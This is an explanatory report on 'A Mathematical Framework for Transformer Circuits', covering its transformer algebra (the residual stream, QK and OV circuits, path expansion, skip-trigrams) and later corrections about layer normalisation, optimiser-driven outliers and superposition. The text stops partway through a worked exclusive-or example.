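# "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" as a teaching text: what it shows, how it is taught, and what later work corrected

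## The transformer, and the small models the paper studied

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* is a web article that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published on 22 December 2021. It concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's numbers what the network computes. The researchers compare this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They rewrote the transformer's equations in a form suited to this work, then used it to analyze networks with at most two layers.

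Interpretability courses now assign "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", and general introductions have adopted its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) explains the inside of a transformer using the paper's picture of a "residual stream", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture that way. Researchers also still use small networks like the paper's, as in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which relies on the same equations. This report covers why a research paper about toy models became a first text for newcomers and which of its lessons need revising. The evidence comes from algebra, measurements on the paper's small trained models, experiments on larger models, and the record of the paper's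 use in courses.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show an example model that continues "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, often including the preceding space, so the example has five tokens. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein.

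The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. It looks this vector up in a learned table, the embedding matrix W_E, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. At this stage the token "for" has the same vector in every sentence. In the simplest textbook design, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

The model keeps a running sum of vectors at each position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it. This is all people in the field mean when they say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream.

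An attention layer moves information from earlier positions to the present one. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Consider one head at the fifth position, "for", in a model whose heads work with vectors of 64 numbers:

1. The head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The products are a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long.
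2. It takes the dot product of the query at "for" with the key at each of the five positions, "for" included, and divides by the square root of 64. The division keeps the scores in a range that training can handle.
3. A function named softmax turns the five scores into five positive weights that sum to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. These weights are one row of the head's attention pattern.
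4. The head adds up the five value vectors in the proportions that the weights give, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, W_O, to restore the full length, and adds the result to the residual stream at "for".

If the weight on "thanks" were 0.7, most of what this head adds at "for" would come from the vector at "thanks". Positions after "for" get no weight, because in training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without this restriction attention could copy the correct token from the next position.

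The MLP layer, which textbooks also call the feedforward layer, comes after attention. It processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In the simplest version, the non-linear function replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are usually about four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream. In the 2017 transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions and each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons. MLP layers contain roughly two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

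Before each attention or MLP layer reads from the stream, most designs apply layer normalisation. For a vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, taken over its own entries, the operation is

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are learned lists of numbers, one entry for each dimension. The purpose is practical: it keeps the numbers in a range where training goes smoothly.

One attention layer and one MLP layer, with their normalisation, make up a block, and a model stacks many blocks. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because softmax uses exponentials, the difference between two logits determines the ratio between their probabilities. In the example, probabilities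 of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the" mean that their logits differ by about 0.29. A component that adds 0.29 to the logit of "the" would make the two tokens about equally likely.

To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. After "all" is appended, Jurafsky and Martin's example model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

Models of this design are called "decoder-only" transformers. The original transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, and later language models kept only the decoder. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey last updated in April 2026, Raschka finds recent open models structurally similar to GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Most now encode position by rotating queries and keys, and use a simplified normalisation. Many also replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller ones,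 called "experts", and run only a few of them for any given token. DeepSeek V3 has 61 blocks, most of which hold 256 experts, with nine active at a time. A student who learns the parts above can still follow the structure of a current model.

### A web article in the style of the Circuits thread

The paper took its form and much of its ambition from an earlier project on vision. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a "thread" of short articles on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons. The contributors proposed to go through the network neuron by neuron and explain each one along with its connections. In the opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find by studying them. The contributors called such pieces of a network "circuits". The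 editors wanted to publish early, exploratory work alongside comments from outside experts.

Chris Olah, the first author of that opening article, went on to lead the Anthropic project, and the two works are clearly similar. The 2021 article appeared on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, with interactive diagrams that let readers point at a word and see where each attention head attends. The page also includes comments from other researchers and later notes by the original group, including a summary of follow-up research as of February 2023 and a correction to one diagram. Elsewhere on the site are a set of exercises and the informal *Transformer Circuit Videos*. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post written at the release, called the combination of paper and videos an interestingly novel format and recommended the videos as an introduction.

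The paper has twenty-five authors. Their contribution statement describes an unusual amount of care over teaching for a research report, which helps to explain the paper's later use in teaching. Olah drafted the text, and Nanda made "major pedagogical improvements" to it. Half a dozen colleagues also improved the exposition by trying different explanations and reporting what worked.

Elhage and colleagues describe their work as "initial, very preliminary steps" and say that they found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work upwards. They hoped to find patterns that would carry over to larger models, and left testing this to a second paper. They were motivated by a concern about safety, because developers and users kept discovering unexpected behaviour in large models, some of it harmful, years after training. Understanding the mechanism might explain such problems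 or even allow people to anticipate them.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not claim much originality for its mathematics. It says that most of its observations were already explicit or implicit in other people's work. An earlier analysis by Dong and colleagues had derived the same expansion of an attention-only network into separate paths. The paper presents its own contribution as using this mathematics to reverse engineer trained models. This helps students separate the equations, which anyone can check with pen and paper, from the claims about what particular trained networks do.

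### The models, and what the researchers set aside

Nelson Elhage created the article's example models, which are decoder-only transformers with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. The zero-layer model only embeds a token and unembeds it. The others typically have 12 heads per layer, of 64 dimensions each, and the residual stream has as many dimensions as those heads combined, which is 768. One example instead has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, for a total of 4,096. Every model takes in up to 2,048 tokens at once.

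Each head in a typical model has four matrices of 64 by 768 numbers, so a layer of 12 heads contains about 2.4 million weights and two layers contain about 4.7 million. The embedding matrix, for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, contains about 38 million. The attention heads, the only part of the network that does more than look up single tokens, are therefore small even by the standards of 2021.

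The largest simplification is the absence of MLP layers, which the researchers call "very dramatic". They left these layers out partly because attention heads posed problems that had never come up in the work on vision models, and studying heads alone allowed a cleaner treatment. They had also had much less success in understanding MLP layers, and they describe this as a major weakness of the work.

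"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes its remaining omissions as superficial and made for clarity. One is biases, the constants that a layer may add after multiplying by a matrix, as in Wx + b. The equations leave them out because any model with biases has an equivalent without them, in which every vector has an extra entry that always equals one and b is an extra column of the matrix. In an attention-only model, the biases also mostly end up as fixed additions to the logits.

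The trained models do use layer normalisation, and only the equations omit it. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and multiplying by γ and adding β are also fixed, so neighbouring matrices can absorb all three. The division by σ varies from one vector to the next, but σ is a single number for each vector, so it can be moved freely through a chain of matrix products. The simplified equations are therefore correct up to a rescaling that depends on the input. The researchers note that this rescaling makes it hard to compare the importance of routes that pass through different sets of layers. They expected that batch normalisation, a related method whose scaling stays fixed once training ends, could replace layer normalisation and remove the difficulty.

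The models add position vectors, made of sine and cosine waves, only to the input from which a head computes its queries and keys, rather than to the residual stream at the start, as in the simplest textbook design. Position can therefore affect where a head attends, but the values it moves and the stream itself carry no direct record of position. The design also excludes a family of algorithms that other transformers can learn, in which heads treat position vectors in the stream as addresses and do arithmetic on them. The paper leaves position out of its main equations because several methods of encoding it were in competition and any of them would complicate the algebra.

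## What algebra shows about the residual stream and a single attention head

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" takes a transformer's equations, which programmers arrange to run fast, and rearranges them to show the model's separate parts. The rearrangement uses only matrix multiplication and doesn't change the model's output.

### The stream as a sum

Take one token position. Let e be the token's embedding, and let f_1, f_2 and so on be the vectors that successive layers add. After n layers the residual stream holds

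e + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n

A layer multiplies the stream by an input matrix W_I, does its own computation, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. If layer 1 computes some list of numbers a, it adds f_1 = W_O^1 a, where the superscript gives the layer. When layer 5 reads the stream, it computes

W_I^5 (e + f_1 + … + f_4) = W_I^5 e + W_I^5 W_O^1 a + …

The product W_I^5 W_O^1 acts like weights connecting layer 1 directly to layer 5, although three layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights". Every pair of layers has them. An attention layer has separate input matrices for queries, keys and values, so it has three sets of virtual weights for each earlier layer.

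Suppose a head in a four-dimensional stream always writes a number along the direction (0, 1, 0, 2). A later head that reads with the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) picks up twice that number. A head that reads with (0, 2, 0, −1) picks up 2 − 2 = 0 times that number, even though it reads the same two coordinates that the first head writes to. To find out whether two components communicate, one has to multiply their matrices.

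Virtual weights describe one route at a time. If layer 3 adds the exact negative of what layer 1 wrote, the virtual weights from layer 1 to layer 5 are unchanged. Seeing the cancellation requires also counting the route through layer 3.

All of this depends on layers adding their outputs with equal weight, which they don't do in some models released in 2026. With a plain sum, the stream's vector grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team behind the Kimi models calls this "dilution". Their alternative, Attention Residuals, gives each layer a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with softmax weights that differ from token to token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of it.

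Other developers run several residual streams in parallel, a design known as hyper-connections. Learned maps combine the streams into one input for each layer, spread the layer's output back over them, and mix them between layers, as *xHC* (2026) sets out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe models with a constrained form of this design. The maps mix whole streams without mixing the coordinates within each stream. With either change, one can therefore still multiply W_I by W_O, but the product needs a further factor for the pair of layers, and that factor can depend on the text. Researchers have only begun to examine how trained models use their parallel streams, as *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes.

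### One head as two matrices

Textbooks usually describe a layer's heads as producing one long vector. Twelve heads each produce 64 numbers, the program lays these end to end to make 768, and a single 768-by-768 matrix multiplies the whole list. Cut that matrix into twelve vertical strips of 64 columns. Each strip multiplies only the numbers from its own head, so the product equals

W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^12 r^12

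where r^1 is the list from head 1, W_O^1 is its strip, and the superscripts now number the heads. Concatenating heads is therefore the same as adding them. The single large multiplication suits the hardware, while the sum makes it plain that heads in the same layer work independently.

Now take one head, and suppose that its attention pattern A is known. A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The multiplications by W_V and W_O act on each position's vector and never mix positions. The averaging between them mixes positions and treats every coordinate alike. The operations can therefore go in any order, and the output at position i is

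h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The paper writes this for all positions at once as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product. The matrix on the left acts across positions, and the matrix on the right acts on the vector at each position. If we lay all the position vectors end to end, the expression becomes an ordinary matrix, with each entry A_ij replaced by the block A_ij W_O W_V. For 2,048 positions of 768 numbers each, this matrix would have about 2.5 trillion entries, so nobody builds it. The notation is useful because the rule (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD merges the three steps into a single term.

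The attention pattern simplifies in a similar way. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of a query W_Q x_i and a key W_K x_j, which equals x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. (The superscript T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns.) Hence

A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)

Here x has one column per position, and the softmax runs over each position's scores, excluding those for later positions. The formula omits the division by the square root of 64, which W_Q can absorb.

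Two matrices describe the whole head. W_QK = W_Q^T W_K determines where it attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it moves. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. If the attention pattern A is fixed, the head is a linear function of the residual stream, because its only non-linear step is the softmax that produces A.

In the paper's typical model, both matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank, the number of independent directions in their output, is at most 64. W_V reduces 768 numbers to 64, and W_O can only spread those 64 numbers along 64 directions. W_OV has 589,824 entries, while its two factors have only 98,304 in total. Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model with the merged matrices would be "horribly inefficient".

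Merging also removes an ambiguity. Multiplying W_V by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_O by that matrix's inverse changes the value vectors but leaves W_OV the same. A single entry of a value vector therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does a single entry of a query or key vector.

Two common features of newer models complicate the formula for A. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This inserts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Some models also divide each query and key by its own size before the dot product, as *IMU-1* (2026) describes, so the score includes a scale that depends on both tokens.

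Researchers still study the product as a single object. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits it into low-rank parts and reports that some of these parts correspond to categories of meaning in large language models.

### A head small enough to compute by hand

Consider two tokens, a stream of four dimensions and a head of one dimension, with no layer normalisation. Let the head's weights be W_Q = (0, 1, 0, 2), W_K = (1, 0, 1, 0) and W_V = (0, 0, 1, 1), and let W_O be the column (0, 1, 0, 2). Each query, key and value is then a single number:

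| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Query | 0 | 1 |
| Key | 3 | 1 |
| Value | 2 | 1 |

In the usual calculation, token 2 has a score of 1 × 3 = 3 with token 1 and 1 × 1 = 1 with itself. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted value is 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 = 1.88, and multiplying by W_O gives an output of (0, 1.88, 0, 3.76). Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is 2 × (0, 1, 0, 2) = (0, 2, 0, 4).

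For the paper's version, first multiply out the two matrices:

```
W_QK =  0 0 0 0        W_OV =  0 0 0 0
        1 0 1 0                0 0 1 1
        0 0 0 0                0 0 0 0
        2 0 2 0                0 0 2 2
```

W_QK and W_OV each have rank one, since the last row is twice the second and the other rows are zero. W_QK times token 1's vector is (0, 3, 0, 6), and the dot product of that with token 2's vector is 3, as before. The score of token 2 with itself is again 1, so the weights are the same. W_OV turns the two stream vectors into (0, 2, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 0, 2). Mixing these in the proportions 0.88 and 0.12 gives (0, 1.88, 0, 3.76), which matches the first calculation without computing a query, key or value.

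Written out in full, A ⊗ W_OV is an 8-by-8 matrix made of four blocks:

```
1.00 × W_OV     0
0.88 × W_OV     0.12 × W_OV
```

The zero block is the rule that token 1 may not look ahead to token 2.

### Subspaces, bandwidth and deletion

The small head can only write along (0, 1, 0, 2), whatever the text. A head in the paper's typical model can write along 64 directions out of 768. The vectors a head can write form a subspace of the stream, and two heads that use separate subspaces need not interfere with each other. Twelve such heads could exactly fill the stream without overlapping, so a second layer of heads would have to share space with the first.

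In a standard transformer, the shortage of dimensions is far worse. Elhage and colleagues consider layer 25 of a 50-layer model. With four neurons per stream dimension in each MLP layer, the layers before it have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their output, and the layers after it have about as many again. They therefore describe the stream's dimensions as memory or bandwidth. They also found that in models with wide streams, the token embeddings and unembeddings lay mostly in a small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest free for other layers. The shortage is one reason to expect superposition, in which features overlap because there are more of them than dimensions.

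Because layers only add, information stays in the stream until some layer adds its negative. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports hints that some components do this, and calls it "memory management". Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they would write back the negative of what they read. Some heads attended mainly to the present token and had large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along a direction that it does not turn. If a head attends entirely to its own position, it adds W_OV x to the stream vector x. This multiplies the content along such a direction by 1 + λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the content is erased when λ = −1.

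This evidence comes from weights and fits more than one explanation. The researchers note that the same components might delete information only under certain conditions.

### What layer normalisation leaves behind

The equations above omit layer normalisation, of which neighbouring weights can absorb everything but the division by σ. To write this out, let C be the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean, and let D be the diagonal matrix that multiplies by γ. A layer that normalises x, multiplies by W and adds b computes

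W · LayerNorm(x) + b = (W D C) x / σ + (Wβ + b)

The matrix W D C and the bias Wβ + b exactly replace the original matrix and bias. For the two tokens in the worked example, σ is about 0.83 and 0.50.

If we include the scale σ but ignore β, a head's output is Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j / σ_j, and its attention scores are x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j). An earlier token's scale therefore affects both how much attention it gets and how much the head takes from it. The scale can vary widely between positions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 models, the stream vector at the first token is typically close to ten times as long as at other positions.

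Baroni and colleagues removed the remaining division to test what it does. In all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced σ with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model, so they replaced one normalisation at a time and kept training in between, for a total of 300 steps on the smallest model and 800 on the largest. Any layer normalisation left in the finished models can be absorbed into the weights.

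These models predicted text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered test set, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. A gap of 0.10 means the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability. Longer training did not close the gap. The largest model also failed so badly on a handful of unfiltered texts that its average loss on the unfiltered set rose from 2.4 to 130.

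The experiment also exposed an error in a common use of the paper's equations. To measure how much a head contributes to a logit, researchers often use direct logit attribution, which multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix, using the σ recorded during the run. Another method is to subtract the head's output from the final stream, recompute σ and measure how far the logit moves. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the two results differed by 49% of the average effect. Without layer normalisation, they agreed exactly. Direct logit attribution correctly calculates one term in the sum at the recorded scale, but it is a poor estimate of what would happen without the head, because removing the head changes σ, which rescales every other term.

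Attribution patching, a second shortcut, uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of swapping in activity from another prompt. It was no more accurate in the altered models than in the original ones, probably because of other non-linear parts of the network.

The scale also affects how confident the model's predictions are. Researchers had earlier identified "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP layer, which have large weights and push all logits up or down together. An equal shift in all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so these neurons act instead by changing σ, and with it the spread of the logits. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the original model's loss rose, but the altered model's did not. The altered models were also overconfident. The simplified equations therefore lose little predictive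 accuracy, but they leave out part of how a trained model regulates its confidence.

Elhage and colleagues suggested batch normalisation to avoid the difficulty, but Baroni and colleagues note that it performs worse in language models. Leading models still use normalisation that depends on the input.

### Whether the stream has favoured axes

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also says that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no coordinate should matter more than any other direction. The argument uses a rotation matrix R, for which R^T R is the identity. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by R^T on the right. The stream then holds Rx instead of x, and a layer that reads it computes

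W_I R^T R x = W_I x

Every layer receives the same input as before, so the model's output doesn't change. Virtual weights don't change either, because the two rotations cancel in the product. The argument also holds with layer normalisation once its fixed parts are in the weights, because σ then depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. In the worked example, one rotation would turn the head's output direction from (0, 1, 0, 2) into (2.24, 0, 0, 0), and another would turn it into (1.12, 1.12, 1.12, 1.12).

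Engineers use this freedom to compress models. A few very large coordinates make it hard to store a network's activations in four bits each. *QuaRot* (2024) describes how to build rotations into a trained model's weights to spread out the large values without changing the output.

The need for such a method suggests that trained models do have unusual coordinates. Tim Dettmers had reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied the effect in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values.

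They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it was almost exactly 3 when they measured the same vectors along randomly rotated axes.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the outliers. Using a normalisation that treats all coordinates alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which confirmed the algebra and made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well, so a transformer does not need favoured axes. This left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the most likely cause, though the researchers said they had not proved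 it.

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on which axes the weights are written in. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves in proportion to the gradient, whichever axes are used. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with each optimiser. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD, so the difference does not come from one model having learned less.

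Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2-style models, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam and about 3 under SGD. Their SGD model predicted text less well, which weakens the comparison. Their stronger evidence comes from a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages along rotated axes. This variant removed the outliers without reducing performance.

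The algebra correctly shows that, in this architecture, a model and its rotated copy compute the same function. It does not determine which of these equivalent models training will produce, and training with Adam makes some more likely than others. A student therefore cannot assume that the coordinates of a trained model's stream are all alike, or that an unusually large one represents something meaningful. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these outliers are by-products of the optimiser.

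Later work on a larger model found more than one cause of the outliers. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Muon keeps the directions of an update but makes their sizes roughly equal, so rotating the axes rotates the update with them. In trial runs with 1.4 billion parameters, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon. It fell to 0.04 only when the researchers also gave normalisation a single scale for all coordinates and added a learned matrix to spread out the embeddings. They still trained the embeddings with Adam. The new model performed about as well as the Adam model at full precision and much better at four bits. The outliers also did not appear in a longer run on one trillion tokens.

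Muon is now common in large models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using it, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a version that treats each head's query weights as a separate matrix, which it says GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also use. Developers typically still train the embeddings with Adam, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). This combination barely reduced the outliers in the trials by Park and colleagues, so a current model may well have favoured axes even if its developers used Muon. Measuring kurtosis takes little compute and can help find these axes, although a value of 3 does not rule them out.

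## What algebra shows about models with no layers or one layer

The zero-layer model only embeds the present token and unembeds it, so the whole model is one matrix:

T = W_U W_E

A "one-hot" vector represents a token using one entry for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so T can be read as a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token.

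The model with no layers has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. If token c follows token b with probability p in the training text, the ideal entry for that pair in the model's table of logits is log p, because softmax then gives back p. The model can only approximate the ideal table, because its embeddings have 768 dimensions, which limits the table's rank to 768. Elhage and colleagues note a parallel with earlier word embeddings. Levy and Goldberg had shown in 2014 that many of these were factors of a similar table.

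The equation also shows that "unembedding" is a slightly misleading name. If W_U undid W_E, T would be the identity matrix, and the model would predict that every token follows itself.

### Multiplying out one layer

In tensor notation, with Id for the identity matrix, a one-layer attention-only model is

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Path expansion means multiplying out the brackets, just as a(1 + b)c becomes ac + abc:

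T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The term Id ⊗ W_U W_E is the direct path, which runs from the token to the logits without passing through a head. It has the same form as the zero-layer model, and every transformer has such a term, however deep. Training no longer makes it match the bigram frequencies exactly, because the heads also contribute to the logits. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often supplies pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

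Every other term is a route through one head, which two tables describe:

- The OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the amount that an earlier token a adds to the logit of each next token c if the head attends entirely to a.
- The QK table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between a present token b and an earlier token a.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables, two for each head and one for the direct path, so about 79 million weights expand into more than 60 billion entries. The expansion adds no information, and two 50,000-by-64 matrices are enough to compute any entry in a head's table.

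Layer normalisation is easier to handle in a one-layer model than in deeper ones. Positional information is not added to the residual stream, so the attention heads read only token embeddings, which can be normalised once, in advance. Only a normalisation just before the unembedding would still rescale the terms.

The QK table leaves out position, which affects the scores separately. A few heads in the one-layer models attended to tokens mainly based on their distance, and one always attended to the current token or the one before it. Position vectors made of sine and cosine waves allow this because moving a fixed number of places rotates the vector by a fixed amount, and training can fit W_QK to that rotation.

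### Freezing the attention patterns

Each A^h in the expanded equation contains a softmax over all the tokens so far, so the logits are not a linear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text, recording every attention pattern on the first run and inserting those patterns on the second instead of computing them. The output is the same, but with the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. One can then list what each earlier token contributed through each head, and these contributions add up to the model's actual logits.

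With the attention pattern frozen, the method gives an exact account of one run but doesn't predict what would happen with a different text. Suppose the present token is "in", and a head gives a score of 2 to "keep" and 0 to a start token, with negligible scores elsewhere. The weight on "keep" is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. If the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 3, the head adds 2.64 to the logit of "mind". If an unrelated token with a score of 4 also appears earlier in the text, the weight on "keep" falls to 0.12, and its contribution to "mind" falls to 0.35. The QK and OV tables haven't changed, so a calculation that kept the old attention pattern would still give 2.64.

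Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote. They add that once a head's attention to a token is fixed, the effect on the output depends only on that token.

### Reading the tables as skip-trigrams

Together, the two tables link three tokens: a source a, a present token b that attends to it, and a next token c whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it "A… BC". They describe a one-layer model as a bigram table combined with a set of skip-trigrams for each head. To see what the heads had learned, they looked for the largest entries.

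Many of the entries were easy to recognise. If "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one head makes "nes" more likely, the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other entries come from markup. If "lambda" appears earlier, a dollar sign and backslash make it more likely again, because the typesetting language LaTeX writes the Greek letter that way. The researchers sometimes typed puzzling entries into a search engine and read the suggested completions.

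Most heads mainly copy: attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The QK table limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. A more complicated kind of copying arises because tokens can include spaces. "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph".

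The paper warns that a head may have a zero entry in these tables only because another head already does the same job. It also warns that scores are hard to compare between different present tokens, because softmax ignores any constant added to all of one token's scores. An entry of 5 in one row of the QK table may therefore mean less attention than an entry of 2 in another. The researchers found no clearly right way to correct for this.

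### Errors that a single head cannot avoid

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but each of a head's tables covers only two. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as a product:

f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) · f_2(a, c)

Here f_1 is the attention that b gives to a, and f_2 is the OV entry from a to c. Let a be "keep", and suppose the head should help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5, "at" gives it 0.4, and the OV entries are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay", the head adds these amounts to the logits:

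| Present token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and no other choice of numbers would prevent this. Attention weights are never negative, so both OV entries must be positive to raise the wanted phrases, and positive entries raise the unwanted phrases too. The products along the two diagonals are always equal (2.0 × 1.2 = 1.5 × 1.6), so the unwanted values cannot both be small while the wanted values are both large.

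Elhage and colleagues call these errors "bugs" and saw them often. The direct path can partly offset them by keeping "bay" unlikely after "in", whatever came before. The researchers did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions, and they left open whether larger models have the same problem.

The limit applies to one head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on skip-trigrams that share a source token but need different outputs. The models had fewer heads than skip-trigrams, and the update concluded that they stored the skip-trigrams in superposition across several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives a simpler explanation, showing that two heads can handle a large number of such skip-trigrams with zero loss.

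In the example above, one head attends from the current token to itself and always raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". If "keep" has appeared, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel. The pair therefore raises these words only when "keep" has appeared, and never raises "bay" after "in". In trained models the split is less neat, and each head handles some of the skip-trigrams.

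The researchers said they were no longer certain that superposition was the right description. They had been counting skip-trigrams per head and so had overlooked what the heads could do together. The cancelling head works because attending to "keep" reduces its attention to the current token.

### Four strings that no sum of skip-trigrams can predict

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, based a general objection on this competition for attention. He and some other readers had understood the paper to claim that a one-layer model is mathematically equivalent to a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams. He showed that this is false using a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter, which is T if the string starts with AC or BD and F otherwise. This pattern is called "exclusive or".

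No single earlier letter helps, because T and F are equally likely after any one of them. Adding up skip-trigrams doesn't help either. Suppose each letter contributes a fixed amount to the gap between the logit of T and the logit of F. Call these amounts a, b, c and d, and let q be everything that comes from Q, which is always the present token. Correct predictions require

```
ACQT:  q + a + c > 0        ADQF:  q + a + d < 0
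BDQT:  q + b + d > 0        BCQF:  q + b + c < 0
```

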